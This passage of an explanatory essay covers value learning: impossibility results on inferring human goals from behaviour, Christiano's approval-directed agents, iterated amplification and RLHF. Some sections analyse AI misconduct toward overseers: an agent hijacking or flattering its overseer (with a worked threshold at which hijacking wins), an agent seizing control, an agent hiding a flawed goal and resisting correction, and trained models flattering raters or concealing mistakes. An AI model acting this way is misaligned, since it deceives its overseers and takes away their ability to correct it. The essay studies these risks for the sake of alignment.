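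The theorem would lead us to expect the result in the 2.6 per cent row. Without the initial assumption that demonstrators are nearly optimal, the program inferred almost worthless rewards, yet on new grids it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, against 63.6 per cent for the version that made the assumption. This is direct evidence for Christiano's premise that predictive accuracy can't separate goals from errors, although it comes from small simulated worlds with biases that the researchers programmed.

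### How far a slightly wrong model misleads

No model of human error will be exactly right, so its usefulness depends on how much damage small inaccuracies do. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved one discouraging result and one encouraging result. The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, the AI can infer a badly wrong reward function even if the human differs from its model by an arbitrarily small amount. But the human in this proof is contrived, with biases at exactly the actions the AI observed.

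The encouraging result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes them to switch. The expected squared error in the inferred reward parameters is then at most a constant times the error in the human model, so a better model gives a tighter guarantee. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash early. The AI's estimate of the goal improved as the researchers moved its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they really played. However, the only unknown part of the reward was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad, so the test provides little evidence about learning a whole set of values.

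Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticised how that work measures error. The numerical distance between two reward functions can be huge when one is a multiple of the other, and tiny when they rank all policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies identically. They proved that, by this measure, the standard models guarantee nothing useful if the AI is even slightly wrong about the person's discount rate or about how the environment works.

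The reason is that large rewards can cancel out. Suppose a reward function gives 1,000 points for entering a room and subtracts them on leaving, adjusted for a discount of 0.99 per step. Someone with that discount behaves the same with or without the bonus, so the AI can't tell from their behaviour whether it is there. If the true discount is 0.98, the two amounts no longer cancel, and each entry leaves 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points over. If the person's real rewards are around 1, this leftover outweighs them in the AI's reward function.

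This is a worst case, and most designers would never consider a reward function with a hidden bonus of 1,000 points. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such functions might avoid the problem, provided that the true one isn't ruled out too, but this adds another assumption about what people want. Together the two papers suggest that better models of human error help, as long as the designers already know roughly what sort of goal to look for.

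More recent work has found similar limits. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning how to get what they want. If the AI knows only that their average performance approaches the best possible, it can in general recover no more than their preferred action in each situation. For example, a commuter who settles on the motorway may never show whether she prefers the train to the river road. Stronger guarantees require something like the Boltzmann-rational model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem from an agent's rewards to its whole model of the world, which observers need to predict the agent's behaviour in new circumstances.

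Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Observation to Intervention* whether an AI can detect a bias from choices alone. Suppose one news site is useful on 20 per cent of visits and another on 60 per cent, and a reader remembers half of the useless visits as useful. To this reader, the sites seem useful 60 and 80 per cent of the time. An unbiased reader would click in exactly the same pattern if the sites really were useful that often. An observer that sees only the clicks therefore learns nothing about which reader it is watching.

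They also found a partial remedy, which is for the observer to make an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. The test may not work for a fixed bias like the reader's. Even when it works, it only helps the observer choose between two models of the user that the designers wrote beforehand. Christiano's lookup table already contains the results of every such experiment, so the remedy helps with scarce data but does not weaken his argument.

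### Why uncertainty does not help

An AI could also assign probabilities to several reward functions. Shah replies that once such an AI has learned everything it can, it will maximise the average of the remaining candidates, which is again a single function. That function will be wrong if the candidates are wrong.

More data won't correct the probabilities either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers behind the Occam paper, points out that evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Suppose the AI starts 90 per cent sure that the smoker's β is 1 and 10 per cent sure that it is −1. After a million more choices, the probabilities are still 90 and 10. The average value of a cigarette over gum is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.8 points, so the AI buys cigarettes. Asking the smoker helps only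 if the AI assumes something about how honest and well informed the answers are. Uncertainty may have other benefits, such as more caution, but it doesn't supply the missing assumption.

### What language models add

Armstrong remarked in the discussion with his critic that dividing behaviour into wants and errors is simple for anyone with a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. It is complicated for anything without one, and very hard to write as code. Language models have since learned much of this ability from text in which people explain what they wanted and where they went wrong. A current model that reads about the graduate student can recognise the planning fallacy without being programmed to. It can also use a smoker's diary to judge whether another cigarette was a pleasure or a relapse.

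This doesn't refute the theorem, because writing is also behaviour. Everything people have written is compatible with the theory that they always lie about what they want. A developer who relies on a language model's verdicts assumes that people are mostly right about their own wants and mistakes. But this assumption is far shorter than a catalogue of biases. Shah similarly suggested in 2018 that an AI could assume that people's words and actions mostly point to the same values, with rules for the cases where they don't.

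The objection is that a model trained on human judgments will reproduce their faults. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which concerns training on human ratings, cites research showing that people can form preferences while being asked about them, in which case there may be no earlier preference for the model to discover. Biechy and colleagues add that language models trained for approval tend to mirror their users' assumptions, so a smoker who says that cigarettes are good for the nerves may hear the model agree.

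How much this matters depends on whom the AI is meant to surpass. Most people, probably including the smoker, would agree that a relapse is a mistake. An AI that applied this shared judgment at every moment of temptation would make better decisions than the smoker does, so reproducing human judgment can be enough to improve on an individual. Christiano's harder cases, such as designing a city, require more. A language model can describe in detail how people disagree about cities, but its training text doesn't establish who is right.

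### Grounding values in evolution

In December 2025, Roger Dearnaley proposed basing the standard on biology. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* defines human values as the preferences that people evolved as a social species, including a liking for parks, honesty and temperatures around 24 °C. AI systems that are already nearly aligned would then work out the details. Dearnaley also wanted the definition to explain when people go wrong, and used the idea of evolutionary mismatch to do this. An evolved preference can misfire in an environment unlike the one that shaped it, as with the taste for sugar, which helped hunter-gatherers but now contributes to diabetes.

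Dearnaley identifies values with evolved preferences, not with the reproductive success that shaped them. This partly avoids Christiano's worry that the brain would turn out to optimise reproductive success. A love of parks, for example, counts as a value even if it no longer helps anyone have children.

The account of errors raises the same difficulty again. If a preference is mistaken whenever it no longer serves reproduction, a couple who use contraception are making a mistake. Dearnaley doesn't draw this conclusion, and concedes that evolutionary psychology can't settle whether an AI should respect preferences that have become harmful. For those cases, Dearnaley returns to the older idea of asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Evolution can then be used to identify where errors are likely, but what counts as an error still depends on people's considered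 judgment.

Dearnaley also acknowledges that evolved moral intuitions leave many questions open, and that much of the field consists of plausible but hard-to-test hypotheses. One commenter objected that evolved values include tribalism and a drive for dominance, which nobody should want in a powerful AI. Some philosophers treat a value's evolutionary origin as a reason to doubt it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) count these arguments among the best empirically motivated reasons for changing people's values and examine what they imply for AI alignment.

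## Approval and amplification as alternatives to inferring values

About six months after the goal inference essay, Christiano defended the less ambitious option in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He conceded the main worry about it, which is that an AI that only helps with its user's current subgoals may leave the hardest problem unsolved. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want to use them. He still thought narrow learning probably goes much further than it first appears, for three reasons.

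The first is that some subgoals are clear, and pursuing them would achieve a lot. People want to stay in control of their AI systems, acquire resources, and better understand the world and their own wishes. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals. It could make a company rich and keep the money under the owner's control without knowing what the owner will want to spend it on. The AI would need a robust concept of "meaningful control", but it could keep asking its users questions as their circumstances changed.

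The second is that an AI could help people think. Suppose a woman deciding whether to move abroad makes a mistake adding up the rents. She was trying to get the sum right, so the AI can correct it without knowing what kind of life would suit her. Christiano presumed that errors in deliberation generally conflict with the person's short-term aims in this way. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less so if she avoids thinking about a parent she would leave behind, because avoiding the thought may be what she is trying to do.

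The third is bootstrapping, in which people use their current AI systems to achieve more than they could alone, including building better AI systems. If people with AI assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, helping them with their short-term goals may be enough.

### Choosing what an overseer would approve

Christiano noted that these reasons were mostly the same as those he had already given for approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a copy of his earlier essay on them, describes an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur understands ordinary language, his designers can directly ask him how good Hugh would say an action was, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood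 the situation and had a few hours to think.

This question avoids the difficulty in the easy goal inference problem because nobody has to sort Hugh's behaviour into goals and mistakes first. Christiano's lookup table already lists what Hugh would say after a few hours of thought, and Arthur's designers can check some of Arthur's predictions by asking the real Hugh.

This limits Arthur to actions that look good to both him and Hugh. If he sees a brilliant chess sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder even after long thought, he won't play it. Christiano expected to raise this limit in several ways. Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Arthur can consider what Hugh would say with more time than anyone could spare, or with powerful computers and many assistants. Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. If he judges billions of these well,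 the program as a whole may play much better than he does.

Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently than agents with goals. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do sloppy work, and Hugh will probably notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction. Because Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of, he can also help repair his own design or replace his overseer with a better one.

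It is not obvious how Hugh should rate actions. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has one of 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, despite the 1 per cent risk of falling into the river.

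Christiano suggested two remedies and thought Hugh should probably use both. One is to judge the decision by what Arthur knew, and reward a crossing only if he knew the bridge was safe. The other is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad the results would be. For example, Hugh could give staying put 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, a safe crossing 1, and a collapse 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but this is now below 0.995, so Arthur stays. He would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.5 per cent.

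The second remedy reintroduces a small part of Hugh's utility function. With these ratings, a collapse is 199 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and Hugh has to get that ratio roughly right. But he needs it only for this decision, and he doesn't have to compare a delay with anything else he cares about.

### The risk of manipulation

A reader of the original essay asked whether Arthur might show Hugh an argument that hijacked Hugh's values and made him approve of whatever Arthur did. Christiano replied that an action can affect its own rating either by being the action Hugh rates or by changing how Hugh rates things, but Arthur considers only the first effect.

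We can put the numbers he used in terms of flattery. Suppose flattering Hugh would raise all his ratings by 0.2, but in any mood he rates an honest report 0.1 higher than flattery. An agent that simply seeks a high score may flatter him, because flattery would get 0.7 and honesty only 0.6. Arthur compares both actions as the same Hugh would rate them, so honesty scores higher whether Hugh is unflattered (0.6 to 0.5) or flattered (0.8 to 0.7).

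The defence is weaker if hijacking would reverse Hugh's preferences. Let the normal Hugh rate hijacking 0.1 and leaving him alone 0.9, while a hijacked Hugh would rate them 1 and 0. If p is the probability Arthur gives to Hugh's being hijacked, the expected ratings are:

Leaving Hugh alone: 0.9(1 − p)

Hijacking him: 0.1(1 − p) + p

Hijacking becomes the better choice for Arthur once p exceeds 4/9, about 44 per cent. So Arthur hijacks Hugh only if he already thinks it fairly likely that he will, and that belief can be self-fulfilling. Christiano admitted it was hard to know what an agent would do here. He put more weight on two other protections. Designers can make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and Hugh can rate each action as he would if it had not been taken.

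Christiano later proposed a more concrete design that is harder to defend in this way. A learning program chooses actions, a human operator scores a small random share of them between −1 and 1, and the program learns to get the highest score it can. The operator uses other AI systems to look for faults in each proposed action, but Christiano wrote that it was unclear how well this would resist manipulation once the systems were much more intelligent than their users.

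In 2026 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, returned to the original idea in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Byrnes compares it to pride. Someone who takes pride in being honest won't trick an admired friend into thinking they are honest, even if the trick is sure to work, because they imagine the friend's disapproval of the trick, and this counts against it before the friend can be deceived. Byrnes takes this as evidence that an intelligent agent can work this way, but offers no method for building one.

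Byrnes also describes two problems that Abram Demski raised in 2018. An AI may consider billions of plans, far more than people can inspect, so it needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, whose judgments may differ from the overseer's own. The overseer may also be unable to judge a plan that depends on science nobody has taught them. Christiano's research on amplification was partly an attempt to solve these problems. Byrnes rejects it because he expects that systems trained this way would never become powerful enough to matter much.

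### Iterated amplification

Christiano gave designing a city as one example of a task where inferring goals probably wouldn't work. Part of that task is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. An AI that learns to imitate a planner's verdicts will copy the planner's mistakes, while one that learns from how well real systems turn out may have to wait ten years for each result. Iterated amplification is meant to give the AI better verdicts to learn from by letting the planner use copies of the AI.

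*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method for an AI that answers questions. The planner splits the main question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost and which passengers it would serve badly. Copies of the AI answer these, and the planner combines their answers into a verdict. The AI then trains to give that verdict directly. At first the AI answers at random, so the planner has to work without its help, and the AI learns to answer only the easiest questions. Once it answers those reliably, the planner can use its answers to solve slightly harder questions, which the AI learns to answer next.

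To save the planner's time, a second model learns to imitate how the planner splits questions and combines answers, and then produces most of the training examples. The process depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of the AI can do better than a single copy. Even a small improvement, such as 10 per cent, gives the AI something to learn from.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five problems with known solutions. A hand-written algorithm took the planner's place, splitting questions and combining answers.

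| Task | What the AI had to find | Times it consulted the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of one variable in a list of up to 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the group that a point belongs to | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
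| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over every input that fits a pattern | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, for example, the algorithm splits the question of where an item goes after 40 shuffles into two. It asks where the item is after 20, then where an item starting from that position would be after 20 more, without supplying the answer for 40 itself.

The AI learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only the thousands of consultations in the table. Amplification did use about twice as much computation per question. Small errors also carried upwards. On the shuffling task, the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the single AI had been at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers to produce one.

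This shows that an AI can learn to answer hard questions by building on easy ones, without anyone giving it the hard answers. It doesn't show that people can usefully split up a question about public transport, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei explained that they had not yet used real people because that would add complications. The experiment also left out the planner's value judgments, such as how many years of building work a faster bus service is worth. Nobody can look that up, whereas a shortest path has a correct length.

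### Which idea came first

Christiano first posted his essay on approval-directed agents on 1 December 2014, about four months before the goal inference essay. These dates don't fit the idea that he turned to approval because he had found goal inference too hard.

The approval essay describes approval as closely related to what Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means describing how to tell what is good instead of describing what is good. Christiano (2012) had already tried to make that idea precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He proposed imagining a computer copy of a person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values the copy eventually settled on. He didn't consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely stated goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it. Approval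 was meant to be more practical, because Hugh could start by judging single actions instead of evaluating the entire future of the universe.

Christiano may have had the goal inference argument in mind before he wrote it down, but he doesn't use it in the 2014 essay. He argues there that approval-directed agents would be easier to define, fail more gently and not lock in their designers' mistakes.

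Amplification came later, and the 2018 paper does use the argument. It says that inferring rewards for tasks beyond human ability would require a very complex model of human thought, and that nobody could identify the right model because nobody observes people's true preferences. Amplification avoids specifying that model. However, this comparison appears in the paper's survey of related work, while the introduction starts from the need to train AI on tasks that people can't judge. The 2014 essay had also already suggested that Arthur could help Hugh oversee him, or oversee a more powerful successor. So the argument gave Christiano a strong justification for an approach he already favoured, and may have made him more confident in it, but it probably didn't cause him to adopt it.

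By November 2018 Christiano was presenting the two as alternatives. In his reply about the pi example, he said he would rather define value "by using the human policy to guide a process of deliberation" than infer some hidden structure behind that policy.

### An error model in disguise

A process of deliberation also needs an assumption about when people are right. A reader of *What is ambitious value learning?* proposed first learning how people want their lives to go. Shah replied in the comments that this assumes people aren't mistaken about *that*. For example, people might say they want to be free from manipulation, but be better off if they let an AI argue with them about what they care about. The reader wanted that freedom only because there was no safe way to let an AI do this.

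Approval-directed agents rely on a similar assumption. Arthur acts on what Hugh would say after a few hours because Hugh's considered judgments are supposedly better than his snap ones. Christiano suggested a few hours at a desk under completely normal conditions, rather than a thousand years, because he worried that someone who thought for that long might stop caring about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation. This choice already assumes a simple theory of human error, in which a few hours of thought remove mistakes and a much longer period may add new ones.

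Amplification assumes that people judge well when they have enough help. Suppose the transport planner cares too little about what happens after the next election. Copies of the AI can work out the costs for the next fifty years, but the planner decides how much the later years count. Unless one of the questions leads the planner to reconsider, the AI will learn the same short-sightedness and apply it to every design. Extra help corrects ignorance and haste much more reliably than it corrects a bias about what is important.

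Christiano has sometimes openly postponed this issue. In a later proposal for making AI forecasts reflect sensible human beliefs, he began with the premise that the person's starting assumptions were reasonable. He said researchers would then have to relax this premise, although he expected much of the improvement to come from amplification or from debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

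An error model remains, but again it is much simpler than a catalogue of biases. It may not have to be exact, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's work. An AI with a roughly correct picture of human preferences will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which gives the user a chance to correct the rest. This works if the AI is wrong about buses, but not if it is wrong about what counts as manipulation, because the user's corrections would then be unreliable too.

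Christiano also suggested *defining* an outcome as valuable to the extent that a person would judge it so after long deliberation. Under this definition, the deliberation can't get the person's values wrong, because its result defines them. But the result still depends on how somebody sets up the deliberation.

### How developers train models now

Christiano later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). In 2018, he and his co-authors wrote that researchers were only beginning to explore training AI on human judgments. This approach has since become standard for language models. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

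This resembles approval-direction in that raters mostly judge the answer itself, without waiting to see its effects on the world. But the language model learns whatever earns a high score, which can include flattering the rater or hiding a mistake. The 2014 essay gave a related warning that if developers select an agent for earning approval in tests, it may not seek approval elsewhere, just as evolution selected people for reproduction without making them reliably maximise it. Christiano later added a note withdrawing his pessimistic conclusion. He had come to think that such training could probably produce approval-directed agents, and his main priority became working out how to do so, or what exactly prevented it.

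Developers also have AI systems rate answers, often according to written principles. A principle such as "do not flatter the user" works as a very short error model, because it classes as a mistake one kind of answer that people tend to rate highly. Developers have to supply this themselves because, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, the ratings alone can't show whether people like flattery or fall for it. A good score also doesn't establish that a model is safe. Anthropic has outlined an approach with many largely independent lines of defence, including inspecting a model's internal workings, running tests that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release.

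When the work is too hard for raters to check alone, AI can help them in roughly the way amplification proposes. A rater may miss a bug in a long program but be able to confirm it once another model points to the line. The assistant could also mislead raters if it has the same blind spots as the model it is checking, or if it is better at persuading people than at finding faults. Researchers can measure this by giving raters problems whose answers only the researchers know, and comparing how often the raters are right with and without help. This test works for bugs, but not for a choice between two transport systems, where the researchers don't know the right answer either. If a planner changes their mind after talking to an AI, researchers can't tell from a record of the conversation whether the planner learned something or gave in.
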